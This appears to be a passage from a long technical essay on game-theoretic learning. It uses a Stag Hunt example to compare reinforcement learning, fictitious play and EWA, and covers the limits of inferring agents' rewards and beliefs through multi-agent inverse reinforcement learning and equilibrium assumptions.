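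A fictitious player still overlooks that her own action may change what the other does next. Suppose Dan is a fictitious player too, and that Carla has hunted hares on one day and stag on another. He puts her probability of hunting stag at 1/2, which is too low for him to join her. If she hunts stag alone once more, his estimate rises to 2/3 and he joins her from then on. She loses 1.2 that day and gains 1 on every later day, so she gains overall if at least two days remain after it. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, call this strategic teaching. Their model with teaching described and predicted players' behaviour better than one in which everybody only adapts. So an agent that carries on after a failure may be looking further ahead than one that changes course, although an observer may think it stubborn or slow to learn.

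Reinforcement learning and fictitious play can be hard for an observer to tell apart, because a failure is also evidence about the other player. In the Stag Hunt, the two rules can predict exactly the same behavior. Suppose the reinforcement learner scores stag by her average payoff from the stag hunts so far, and let f be the fraction of those hunts that Dan joined. Her score is then 2.2f − 1.2, by the same calculation as the expected value of hunting stag earlier. The fictitious player uses f as her probability that Dan will come, so she arrives at the same number. As long as Carla has hunted stag every day, the two rules therefore rank her actions identically, and she gives up on stag on the same day under either. After one success and one failure, for example, the average payoff is −0.1 and the estimated probability is 1/2, which is below the threshold of 6/11, so both rules lead her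 to hunt hares.

The two rules predict different choices only after Carla has switched to hares. Suppose Dan hunts stag on the next day and Carla hears about it. If she is a fictitious player, her estimate of the chance that Dan hunts stag rises to 2/3, and she goes back to stag. If she is a reinforcement learner, her average payoff from stag is still −0.1 because she wasn't hunting stag that day, so she stays with hares. To tell the rules apart, the observer has to watch how Carla reacts to payoffs she would have received from the action she did not take.

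### One formula for both rules

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, made this reaction a number that researchers can estimate. In their model, usually shortened to EWA, each action s has an attraction A_s(t) after round t. The attractions change according to

N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1,

A_s(t) = [φN(t − 1)A_s(t − 1) + w_s(t)π_s(t)] / N(t).

Here π_s(t) is the payoff that action s earned, or would have earned, against what the others did in round t. The weight w_s(t) is 1 if the agent chose s and δ if it did not. So δ measures how much attention the agent gives to forgone payoffs, from none at 0 to full at 1.

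The other parameters concern memory and noise. The parameter φ sets how much of an old attraction is kept in the next round. N(t) is the agent's accumulated experience, counted in rounds, and ρ sets how much of that experience carries over. If ρ is 0 and N starts at 1, N stays at 1 and attractions are running totals of payoffs. If ρ equals φ, they are weighted averages of payoffs. The agent then applies the softmax rule to the attractions, with λ as the inverse of the noise σ.

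Reinforcement learning is the case with δ = 0 and ρ = 0. Belief learning, which includes fictitious play, is the case with δ = 1, ρ = φ, and initial attractions that match the payoffs the agent expects at the start.

We can isolate the effect of δ by setting φ = 1, ρ = 0 and λ = 1, and starting both of Carla's attractions at 0, so that she is equally likely to hunt stag or hares. On Monday she hunts stag and Dan doesn't. The attraction of stag becomes 0 + 1 × (−1.2) = −1.2, and the attraction of hares becomes 0 + δ × 0 = 0, whatever δ is. On Tuesday she hunts hares while Dan hunts stag. The attraction of hares stays at 0. Hunting stag would have given her a payoff of 1, so the attraction of stag becomes −1.2 + δ × 1.

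| | Attraction of stag, δ = 0 | Attraction of stag, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0 (chooses stag 50% of the time) | 0 (50%) |
| **After Monday** | −1.2 (23%) | −1.2 (23%) |
| **After Tuesday** | −1.2 (23%) | −0.2 (45%) |

Monday's failure produces the same change under both rules, so we can learn about δ only from Tuesday, when Carla missed a hunt that would have succeeded.

The result for Monday depends on hares being worth exactly 0. Adding 2 to every payoff leaves the preferences unchanged, but makes a lone stag hunt worth 0.8, hares worth 2 and a joint hunt worth 3. With δ = 1, stag ends Monday at 0.8 and hares at 2, so Carla still hunts stag 23 per cent of the time. With δ = 0, stag ends at 0.8 and hares stay at 0, so the failed hunt makes her more likely to hunt stag, and she now does so 69 per cent of the time.

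Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, proves more generally that adding a constant to an agent's utility leaves its learning unchanged only if the agent treats chosen and unchosen actions alike. A reinforcement learner needs a dividing line between success and failure, and the observer can't assume it lies at zero dollars. So saying that Carla dropped a failed strategy assumes something about what she counts as failure. The theorem also suggests a test, at least if utility rises steadily with money. An observer could pay players a fixed bonus every round and see whether it changes how they learn.

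Camerer and Ho fitted their model to three sets of experimental data. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, about halfway between the two rules. They generally rejected both pure rules in favour of the mixture, though belief models did better in some games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In an earlier working paper under the same title, Camerer and Ho (1997) also reported that reinforcement models often fitted the choices used for estimation better than belief models did, but predicted the remaining choices worse.

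An agent can have a δ of 1 without predicting anything. On Tuesday, Carla may regret missing a good hunt and feel drawn to stag as a result, without forming any view of what Dan will do on Wednesday. The formula is the same whether she is regretting or predicting. Her response to the sale of the hare traps would be a better test of anticipation, but a strict fictitious player would fail it too. She counts only past frequencies, so she would ignore the sale and stay with hares, just as a reinforcement learner would. Distinguishing belief learning from reinforcement learning therefore doesn't settle whether an agent anticipated others, because a belief learner can still be unable to use the most obvious evidence about what its partner will do next.

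### Can statistics recover the learning rule?

Even the narrower question is hard to answer with data. An experimenter who fits learning models to people's choices never finds out which rule they actually used. In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, Salmon (2001) avoided this problem by simulating players with known learning rules. He recorded their choices in games where players move simultaneously, then tested whether four standard statistical methods could identify the rule behind the data, and found that it was difficult with all four.

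Different learning rules often lead to much the same behaviour. Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, found that reinforcement and belief-based models made qualitatively similar predictions for his experiment, with play cycling around the Nash equilibrium. James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, simulated 50 rounds of bidding by agents that used experience-weighted attraction (EWA) learning. In this model, δ is the weight an agent gives to the payoffs of actions it didn't take. When agents with full memory bid against a randomly drawn price, δ = 0 and δ = 1 gave statistically indistinguishable results for most settings of the remaining parameter. Conversely, agents with identical parameters often developed very different bidding habits because they had randomly drawn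 different values and prices.

The effects of the parameters can also be hard to tell apart. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, studied matching pennies, in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Many combinations of λ and δ with the same product fitted nearly equally well, so they could not easily distinguish slight attention to forgone payoffs from a weak response to attractions in general. When λ = 0, the agent chooses at random and the other parameters have no effect. Random choice is also the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, so an observer cannot tell from equilibrium play how the players learned it.

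Differences between people create a further bias. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that pooling everyone's data and assuming a single set of parameters can make the comparison strongly favour reinforcement learning. Suppose half the hunters in a village prefer hares and the other half prefer stag. Each hunter's past choices predict her future ones, so a model in which people repeat their past choices will fit well, even if no hunter has learned anything from a payoff. Researchers are then likely to underestimate how much people think about others.

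Fudenberg and Levine (2009) left most work on fitting learning models out of their review, *Learning and Equilibrium*, mainly for lack of space, though they also cited Salmon's and Wilcox's results.

More data would help with some of this. Xie notes that Salmon simulated only 40 subjects, a common size for experiments at the time, whereas some later experiments had around 1,000. Xie simulated 500 pairs of players over 50 rounds of a game much like the Stag Hunt, where a safe action paid $4 and a risky one paid $9 if both players took it and $1 otherwise. When he estimated the players' utility for money together with their learning rule, he recovered both quite accurately.

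Xie's model has separate weights for forgone payoffs that would have been better than the actual one and for those that would have been worse. The true weights were 0.8 and 0.5, but when he assumed instead that utility equals money, the estimates were 0.52 and 1.76. The wrong utility function falsely made players seem to care most about the bad outcomes they had avoided. In real experimental data, he rejected the assumption that utility equals money, and found that players were averse to risk and treated a payoff of zero as a failure.

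Xie's result seems to me a fair answer to the worry about sample size, but it depends on every simulated player having the same utility function and the same fixed rule, from the family of rules he fitted. Salmon's follow-up experiment, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, collected additional kinds of data and found support for the idea that people change their learning rule as they play. Someone may start by avoiding moves that turned out badly and only later begin to think about the other player.

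Recent studies add forward-looking play as a possible explanation. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 67 people played an employee who could work or shirk while an employer decided whether to inspect. The participants thought the employer was a person, but it was a program that adapted to them. Over 150 rounds, a model in which players consider how their choices influence the employer fitted people's choices better than reinforcement learning or fictitious play. The margin was modest, though. The forward-looking model's advantage over a model with no learning was about 2.3 times the standard error.

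Sohail and colleagues also put language models in the employee's place, and in some runs asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. All three models that played both with and without this step earned more with it. But only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, while DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Earning more when asked to predict is therefore weak evidence that an agent anticipated correctly. Groups of players that switched actions more often tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from being less predictable.

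Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, searched for rules automatically instead of choosing candidates in advance. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs, to look for short programs that predict how players behave in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from 411 people who each played 300 rounds against computer opponents. The best simple programs for people and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both combined scores for actions with a model of the opponent, though Gemini's program had a more elaborate model of the opponent. This agrees with Camerer and Ho's finding that neither rule is enough alone. But Wang and colleagues warn that even programs that predict well "may not correspond to actual causal mechanisms of behavior".

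### Changes that come before a loss

The timing of an agent's change in strategy can reveal more than how well a model fits. Suppose Carla and Dan have hunted stag successfully for weeks. One morning she sees Dan limping and takes her hare traps instead. Hunting stag has never gone badly for her, so reinforcement learning would not explain the switch.

Say that a Carla who makes predictions would choose hares on 95 per cent of such mornings, and a Carla who goes by payoffs would do so on 5 per cent, by an occasional lapse. The switch then multiplies the odds in favour of anticipation by 19. But the observer may have missed something. If there is a one in five chance that a recent hunt failed while nobody was watching, and a payoff-driven Carla would choose hares on 75 per cent of mornings after a failure, her overall probability of choosing hares is

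0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.19,

and the switch multiplies the odds by only 5. The chance of a missed loss has removed most of the evidence. It also matters what counts as a loss for Carla. A hunt that looked successful to the observer may have disappointed her.

A payoff learner can also change early because of experience with past partners. Carla may have gone out with several limping partners over the years and come home with nothing. If she keeps a separate score for hunts with a limping partner, she will avoid stag this morning before anything goes wrong with Dan. Dafoe and colleagues would count this as a kind of understanding, since they allow predictions to be implicit in a strategy shaped by trial and error or evolution. It doesn't meet the stricter definition of anticipation, which is choosing an action because of a prediction. The distinction matters when the sign is new. If Dan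 has sold his spear, and no partner of Carla's ever did that before, she has no score to consult and has a reason to change only if she can work out what a hunter without a spear will do.

The number of rounds left is also useful evidence. Carla's lone stag hunt was worthwhile only if at least two days remained in which Dan could join her. If she keeps hunting stag after a failure early in the season but gives up after the same failure on the second-to-last day, she is probably considering how her action will affect Dan's. Neither reinforcement learning nor fictitious play accounts for how many days are left.

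None of this rules out a change in preferences, which can happen at any time, with or without a loss. In many cases the loss does come first, as when people contribute less and less to a common fund or pricing programs stop undercutting each other, so timing alone can't show why the behavior changed.

### When the other player is also guessing

Carla only had to predict whether Dan would turn up. In many games the other player is also trying to predict the agent, and an agent that anticipates others has to take that into account. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses Texas hold'em to show how quickly this becomes complicated. Without betting, two players' cards and the cards on the table can be dealt in about 2.8 trillion ways. Even with limited rounds of betting, the two-player game has a complexity of around 10^18.

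The game is difficult partly because of its size and partly because players must reason about one another. In Manheim's account, a player must first estimate her chances from the cards, then revise that estimate based on the others' bets, which depend on cards she can't see and may be meant to deceive her. She must then choose her own bet, considering how the others will interpret it. She has to repeat this reasoning for the possible combinations of cards every time she acts.

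The number of explanations an observer must consider multiplies with each level of reasoning about what others think. Suppose Bob could be a cautious, bold or deceptive player, and could think Alice is any of the three. Alice must then consider nine possible Bobs. If Bob also has a view about which of the three Alice thinks he is, there are 27. Adding a third player multiplies the number again, because Bob has views about that player too. Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that people can follow at least seven levels of such reasoning.

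Suppose Alice raises with a strong hand, loses a lot of money, and only calls in the next hand. She may be avoiding raises because the last one lost her money. She may think Bob has good cards again. She may think Bob now expects her to be reckless and will call any bluff. Or she may have an excellent hand and be slow playing, which means betting less than her cards justify so that Bob will put more money in the pot. In that case her earlier loss helps her, because it gives her a believable reason to look timid. Both Bob and an observer who knows that people avoid what has just hurt them will then misread her.

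No real player works through all these possibilities. Manheim argues that any agent, human or machine, must simplify, and that many systems treat other agents' behaviour as noise. People's first guesses can be almost as crude. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, a 2026 study, participants stated their beliefs about other players' strategies, so the researchers did not have to infer them from actions. Before the first match, 187 participants had nearly uniform beliefs, as if the others would pick a strategy at random, which is what level-k theory assumes a level-1 player believes. Someone who best responds to such beliefs is, strictly speaking, anticipating others, but her prediction uses no information about the person she is facing, so if her first choice goes badly, the loss may be the first thing she learns about that person.

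## What can be recovered if the agents are assumed to be in equilibrium?

An observer who does not know what agents expect of one another can assume that their expectations are correct. This is the usual approach in *inverse game theory*, which estimates the preferences of interacting agents from their joint behaviour. If the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, each plays a best response to what the others do, so the observer can infer an agent's beliefs from the behaviour of the others. The assumption is most plausible for agents who have dealt with each other for a long time.

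Suppose Carla and Dan have both hunted hares every day for years. If we don't assume equilibrium, Carla's choice fits any value u that she might put on a joint stag hunt, provided she thinks Dan is unlikely enough to hunt stag. If we do, she knows that Dan will hunt hares, so the probability p that she gives to his hunting stag is 0. Her choice then shows that she likes hunting hares at least as much as hunting stag alone. But even though the observer now knows what she believes about Dan, her choice shows nothing about u, because a joint hunt has no chance of happening and its value can't affect what she does.

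If they had hunted stag together every day instead, p would be 1, and the observer would learn that Carla likes a joint hunt at least as much as hunting hares, but not how much she would mind hunting stag alone. An equilibrium shows how an agent ranks the outcomes it could bring about given what the others actually do, but not what payoffs it would get if the others did something else.

### The feasible reward set

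Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which rewards fit an observed equilibrium. Their setting is a Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to several agents. In each state s, the agents act at the same time. Their joint action a determines each agent's reward R_i(s,a) and the probabilities of the next state. The feasible reward set contains every collection of reward functions, one for each agent, that satisfies

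V_i(s; π_i, π_−i) ≥ V_i(s; π′_i, π_−i)

for every agent i, every state s and every alternative strategy π′_i. Here π_i is the agent's observed strategy, π_−i stands for the observed strategies of everybody else, and V_i is the total discounted reward that agent i can expect from state s onwards.

For strategies without any randomness, Freihaut and Ramponi turn this definition into a formula:

R_i(s,a) = V_i(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) V_i(s′) − D_i(s,a) A_i(s,a).

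As with a lone agent, the observer may pick any number V_i(s) as the value of each state, and the first two terms give the immediate reward consistent with those values. If the current state is worth 8, the next one is worth 10 and β is 0.9, the immediate reward must be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. Other values could make the immediate reward for the same action positive.

The last term covers an agent's own departures from equilibrium. D_i is 1 if agent i alone departs from the observed joint action, and 0 otherwise. A_i is what the agent loses by departing, which can be any non-negative number.

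The formula needs one correction. When some other agent departs, agent i's reward can be anything, but D_i is 0 in those cases, so the printed version fixes the reward at its first two terms. The definition contains no such restriction, and Freihaut and Ramponi's own example does not follow it.

That example is a Stag Hunt with a single round, in which the observer sees both players hunt stag. There is one inequality for each player. Carla's payoff from the joint hunt must be at least as high as her payoff from hunting hares while Dan hunts stag, and the same goes for Dan with the roles swapped. Each player has four payoffs, and the other two are completely free. Here are two of the games that Freihaut and Ramponi show to be feasible, next to the true payoffs of Carla and Dan:

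| Carla's and Dan's choices | True game | First inferred game | Second inferred game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **stag, stag** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **stag, hare** | −1.2, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **hare, stag** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **hare, hare** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first inferred game, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so neither hunter needs to trust the other, and both hunting hares is no longer an equilibrium. The second inferred game has two equilibria that the true game lacks, in which one hunter goes for the stag and the other for hares. A planner who relied on that game might send Carla after the stag alone, and she would lose 1.2 in the true game.

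Such a mistake can greatly reduce the agents' rewards when its effects last. Freihaut and Ramponi describe two agents who each get 1 in every later round if their first choices match, and 0 in every later round if they differ. An observer who has only seen them match on one option can infer rewards under which a mismatch is just as good. Agents trained on those rewards may settle on a mismatch and lose on the order of 1/(1 − β), which is 100 if β is 0.99.

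Knowing the game's other equilibria would help the observer rule out wrong rewards. An observer who knew that hunting hares separately is also an equilibrium could infer that each hunter does at least as well with hares as with stag when the other hunts hares. Neither inferred game meets this condition. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore suggest a stricter definition, which admits only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game remains an equilibrium. But agents who have settled into one equilibrium don't display the others, and Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge that computing even a single equilibrium is intractable in general.

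The stricter definition would also leave an important preference unknown. Adding 5 to both of Carla's payoffs when Dan hunts hares changes none of her best responses, so every equilibrium survives. But she now gets 5 when they both hunt hares and only 1 when they both hunt stag. Neither hunter alone can move the pair from one equilibrium to the other, so no equilibrium condition compares the two. An observer who relies on these conditions can't tell whether a village is stuck hunting hares or prefers hunting them.

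More data do not shrink the feasible set. They only help the observer estimate it, and Freihaut and Ramponi give an upper bound on how many samples that takes. To ensure that no agent could gain more than ε by abandoning the recovered equilibrium, the number of samples needs to grow no faster than

β² R² |S| |A₁| … |Aₙ| / ((1 − β)⁴ ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors. R is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states and |A₁| to |Aₙ| are the numbers of actions open to each agent. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions in every state. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 12,000. The bound also assumes that the observer can try out any joint action in any state to see where it leads, which is feasible in a simulator and hardly anywhere else.

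### Threats that nobody carries out

Some of the missing payoffs are the reason for the behaviour the observer sees. Suppose Nora owns the only bakery in town, and Omar could open another one. If he did, Nora could keep her prices or start a price war. Year after year, Omar stays out. Here are two possible explanations, with Omar's payoff first:

| | Omar stays out | Omar opens, Nora keeps her prices | Omar opens, Nora starts a price war |
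|---|---|---|---|
| **Omar fears a price war** | 0, 4 | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Omar doesn't want a bakery** | 0, 4 | −1, 2 | −2, 0 |

In the first row, Nora would start a price war if Omar opened a bakery, because that gives her 2 instead of 1. Omar knows this and stays out, although he would like to have a bakery. In the second row, Nora would keep her prices, but Omar would still lose 1 by opening. Both rows describe an equilibrium, and both produce a town with one bakery and no price wars. But if the town banned price wars, Omar would open a bakery in the first case and stay out in the second.

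In equilibrium, Omar predicts Nora correctly, but the observer can't infer his prediction from her behaviour because she has never had to react to a rival. The problem of unknown beliefs therefore remains wherever an agent's choice depends on what others would do in a situation that never arises. Freihaut and Ramponi's definition avoids this by treating every agent's whole strategy as known, including what they would do in states that nobody reaches, but a real record of behaviour doesn't contain that information.

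The same gap exists when players move simultaneously. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players who always choose the second of two actions. This play is an equilibrium regardless of what each player would get if the other chose the first action. If one player's preferences changed and it began to choose the first action, the observer would have no basis for predicting how the other would respond.

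### What mistakes reveal

If Omar occasionally opened a bakery by mistake, the observer would see how Nora reacts, so noisy behaviour can be more informative than perfect play. In a quantal response equilibrium, as with a lone agent, the observer can also infer how inferior an action is from how often it is chosen.

Let Carla and Dan play the Stag Hunt with noise σ = 1. In the resulting equilibrium, each hunts stag on about 44.5 per cent of days. Let q be the share of days on which Dan hunts stag. Let g be what Carla gains by choosing stag over hares when Dan hunts stag, and h what she gains by it when he hunts hares. The softmax rule implies

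σ log [π(stag)/π(hare)] = qg + (1 − q)h.

The left side is log(0.445/0.555), or about −0.22. The true values are g = 1 and h = −1.2, and the right side is indeed 0.445 − 0.666 ≈ −0.22. The observer now has an equation where perfect play gave only an inequality, and it involves both of Dan's actions. But it is a single equation with two unknowns, and very different preferences satisfy it:

| g | h | What Carla wants |
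|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | to do the same as Dan (the true game) |
| 2 | −2 | to do the same as Dan, more strongly |
| 0 | −0.4 | never to hunt stag alone, with no preference when Dan hunts stag |
| −2 | 1.2 | to do the opposite of Dan |

Freihaut and Ramponi compared rewards inferred from noisy equilibria with rewards inferred from Nash equilibria in simple simulated games. Those inferred from noisy equilibria correlated better with the true rewards and created no new equilibria in non-random strategies. In other games, rewards inferred from noisy equilibria can create such equilibria, as the last row of the table shows. If both hunters had g = −2 and h = 1.2, they would hunt stag just as often as Carla and Dan do, but the game would have two new equilibria in which they hunt different animals.

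The shortage of equations gets worse in larger games. With 10 states and 3 actions for each of two players, each player has 90 unknown rewards, because the reward depends on both players' actions. The player's behaviour still supplies only 20 independent numbers, the same as for a lone agent with 30 unknowns. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the observer can study each action's average reward, weighted by how often the other player takes each of its actions. The theory for a lone agent applies to these averages, and so does the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found in the lone-agent case.

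Further assumptions can supply the missing equations. In an earlier version of the paper, Freihaut and Ramponi work through a Stag Hunt in which hunting stag together pays 3, hunting hares together pays 1 and everything else pays 0. One hunter has noise of 2 and the other has noise of 1, so they hunt stag 78 and 89 per cent of the time respectively. An observer who knows both noise levels, and knows that the hunters have the same payoffs, gets two different equations for g and h, and solving them gives the correct values of about g = 3 and h = −1. If the noise levels were equal, the two equations would be identical and one of the unknowns would remain free. Watching Carla with a partner who behaves differently from Dan would also give a second equation.

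Another assumption is that an agent's reward is the sum of one part that depends on its own action and another that depends on the other agent's. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant, if the observer sees two environments that differ enough. But the assumption is very restrictive, because in a one-round game it makes g equal to h. Carla would then gain the same amount from choosing stag whatever Dan did, so the game would not be a Stag Hunt.

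Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are easier because one set of payoffs describes both players. Freihaut and Ramponi cite a 2025 result by Liao and colleagues for the case where these payoffs are a weighted sum of known features. The result gives a condition under which noisy play identifies the weights uniquely.

### Is there only one noisy equilibrium?

Noise does not always make the equilibrium unique, though Freihaut and Ramponi present it as a way to do this, so that the observer need not ask which equilibrium the agents are playing. Carla and Dan's game has one noisy equilibrium when σ = 1. When σ = 0.25 it has three, in which they hunt stag about 1, 58 and 98 per cent of the time.

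There is only one equilibrium when σ is above 0.55, because the hunters then react weakly enough to each other. If Dan becomes slightly more likely to hunt stag, Carla's advantage from hunting stag rises by 2.2 times the change in his probability. Under the softmax rule, her own probability then rises by at most 2.2/(4σ) times that change, which is less than the change itself when σ is above 0.55. If there were two equilibria, the difference between Dan's probabilities in the two equilibria would cause a smaller difference between Carla's, which would cause a still smaller difference between Dan's. This is impossible, because the difference between Dan's probabilities would have to be smaller than itself.

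In zero-sum games the noisy equilibrium is unique at any noise level. If there were two equilibria, pairing a player's strategy from one with the opponent's strategy from the other would also give an equilibrium. The player would then have two different softmax responses to the same opponent strategy, but the softmax rule allows only one.

The equation for g and h holds in every equilibrium, even when there are several. An observer who saw the same hunters in two of them would also get the second equation. But several equilibria make behaviour harder to predict. Someone who knew Carla's and Dan's payoffs exactly, and knew that σ was 0.25, still couldn't say whether they would nearly always hunt stag or nearly never.

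Low noise also causes a practical problem. In the equilibrium where the hunters choose stag about 1 per cent of the time, the observer has to wait months to see a few stag hunts. Freihaut and Ramponi's upper bound on the number of samples needed for noisy play is their bound for perfect play divided by Δ⁴, where Δ is a lower limit on the probability of the rarest action. This makes the bound about 26 times larger if the hunters choose stag 44.5 per cent of the time, and about 100 million times larger if they choose it 1 per cent of the time. The observer may need far fewer samples than this, but it is hard to collect information from mistakes when agents seldom make them.

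### Finding rewards that fit

Setting every payoff to zero makes any behaviour an equilibrium, just as a zero reward explains any behaviour by a lone agent. Researchers usually exclude such solutions by assuming that a small number of parameters determine the payoffs. This assumption also makes the calculation manageable. Suppose 20 hunters each choose between stag and hares, and each hunter's payoff depends only on their own choice and those of two neighbours. Eight numbers describe one hunter's payoffs, so 160 describe the game. If each hunter's payoff could depend on all 20 choices, the game would need about 21 million.

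*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) shows that in games with such compact descriptions, a computer can find fitting payoffs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The result requires the observer to know the game's structure, which here means who is whose neighbour. If the observer has to infer the structure along with the payoffs, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Even when a fast algorithm exists, the payoffs it finds may be wrong, because different payoffs can fit the same data.

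Kuleshov and Schrijvers work with *correlated equilibrium*, which is more general than Nash equilibrium. It allows the agents' choices to depend on signals, as when drivers obey a traffic light. The agents are in a correlated equilibrium if nobody could gain by systematically disobeying their signals, for example by driving whenever the light is red.

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, use correlated equilibrium to predict behaviour without first deciding which payoffs are the true ones. They assume that an agent's payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and petrol used, with unknown weights. An agent's regret is the average amount it could gain by always replacing one action with another. They require that, for every possible set of weights, the largest regret in the predicted behaviour be no greater than the largest regret in the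 observed behaviour. Because the observer does not know the weights, only this condition ensures that the agents would not prefer their actual behaviour to the prediction. Many predictions usually satisfy it, so they choose the most random one, which adds as little as possible to what the data support.

The method was tested on seven simulated drivers, each with a choice of four routes home, which makes 16,384 possible combinations. The drivers mainly wanted to save time and cared a little about petrol. The method came close to its best performance after only 16 observations. Simply counting how often each combination occurred did better only after about 10,000 observations.

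Counts are also of no use when the game changes. In one test, Waugh and colleagues added a highway to the road network and measured how improbable the drivers' new behaviour was under each method's predictions. Lower scores are better, and a perfect prediction would score about 2.7. Their method scored 3.09 and a standard statistical model scored 4.18. Their method also scored better after they added a driver, made petrol matter more and put roadworks on the main road. These are good results, but the method was given the features that mattered to the drivers, and the drivers were close to an equilibrium. An observer of real traffic would have to guess which features matter and whether the drivers are close to an equilibrium.

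An observer who needs a single set of payoffs must have a rule for choosing one. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (2025) proposes choosing the incenter of the set of parameters consistent with the observed equilibria. In a triangle, the incenter is the centre of the largest circle that fits inside, so it is as far as possible from the nearest side. Parameters chosen this way can therefore be slightly off and still explain the equilibria. Like Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule, this rule provides no evidence that the chosen payoffs are the true ones.

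### Rewards that fail against new opponents

Fu and colleagues use a simpler method to find rewards that fit the observed behaviour. They apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to each agent in turn, treating the other agents' observed behaviour as part of its environment. The method succeeds by the usual standards. They prove that the observed behaviour is close to an equilibrium of the inferred rewards. In one-round games, the behaviour that these rewards produce is also close to an equilibrium of the true game.

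They also show how little those standards guarantee. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach an intersection, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, they crash and get −10 each. Fu and colleagues gave their method one equilibrium, in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. It inferred that the first driver gets 0.255 from swerving and −0.245 from going straight, whatever the second driver does. For the second driver, it inferred 0.267 from going straight and −0.233 from swerving.

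These rewards reproduce the behaviour perfectly, but under them the two drivers have no conflict, and the first simply likes swerving. The first driver would therefore go on swerving even if the second began to swerve too, whereas in the true game the first driver would then go straight.

Fu and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in simulated auctions, where four bidders competed for an item and the highest bidder won and paid their own bid. They inferred the first bidder's reward in two ways. In the first, they used a neural network, which can represent almost any reward function. In the second, they assumed that a winner gets the value of the item minus the price, so they only had to estimate how much the bidder valued the item on average. They then made the other three bidders value the item less and let an agent bid according to each inferred reward.

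| First bidder's average payoff | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| **Copying the old bidding strategy** | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| **Reward inferred by neural network** | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| **Reward inferred as value minus price** | 0.252 | 0.458 |

Against the new rivals, a bidder using the neural network's reward earned about 79 per cent as much as one using the true reward. This was no better than copying the old strategy, though the results varied too much between runs for the small gap between the two to mean much. A bidder using the reward with one unknown number earned 99 per cent, because Fu and colleagues had built in an assumption that the simulated bidders satisfied exactly. A real bidder who also enjoyed winning, or wanted to hurt a particular rival, would violate that assumption.

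### Which equilibrium are they playing?

Even an observer who knows everybody's preferences may be unable to predict what they will do. Two people who meet in a corridor both want to avoid a collision, which they can do by both keeping left or both keeping right. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for a robot that moves among people. The robot knows that everyone wants to reach their destination without much effort, haste or danger of collision, but not who will pass whom on which side.

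Their robot computes many possible equilibria, each from a different first guess about how everyone will move. As the people move, it compares their positions with what each equilibrium predicts and updates each equilibrium's probability by an approximate form of Bayes' rule. It then plays its own part in the most likely one. In simulations with one robot and two people, the robot predicted the people's paths more accurately than it could without this inference, and the robot and the people all did better by their own objectives. The method relies on the people having already agreed on an equilibrium between themselves. It also relies on the robot being given the people's preferences, which are what an observer in inverse game theory is trying to infer.

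An observer who knows neither the agents' preferences nor their conventions can mistake a convention for a preference. Someone who always passes on the left may like the left side, or may expect others to keep left. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that people may have cultural or other preferences that the robot's model leaves out.

Combining data from groups in different equilibria can lead to a stranger mistake. Suppose there are many pairs of hunters with the same preferences as Carla and Dan. In 90 per cent of the pairs both always hunt stag, and in the rest both always hunt hares. An observer who pools the data sees that hunters choose stag 90 per cent of the time, and assumes that they are all playing one equilibrium in which everyone randomises. People randomise in a Nash equilibrium only if they are indifferent between their options, so the observer solves

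0.9u − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0

and concludes that a joint stag hunt is worth u ≈ 0.13 to them. The true value is 1. If only half the pairs hunted stag, the same reasoning would give u = 1.2, so the more often people hunt stag together, the less the observer thinks they like it. The observer could catch the mistake by looking at pairs instead of individuals. If the hunters really randomised independently, 18 per cent of the pairs would split up on any given day, with one hunting stag and the other hares, and here none ever do.

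## What can be recovered if the agents misjudge each other or are still learning?

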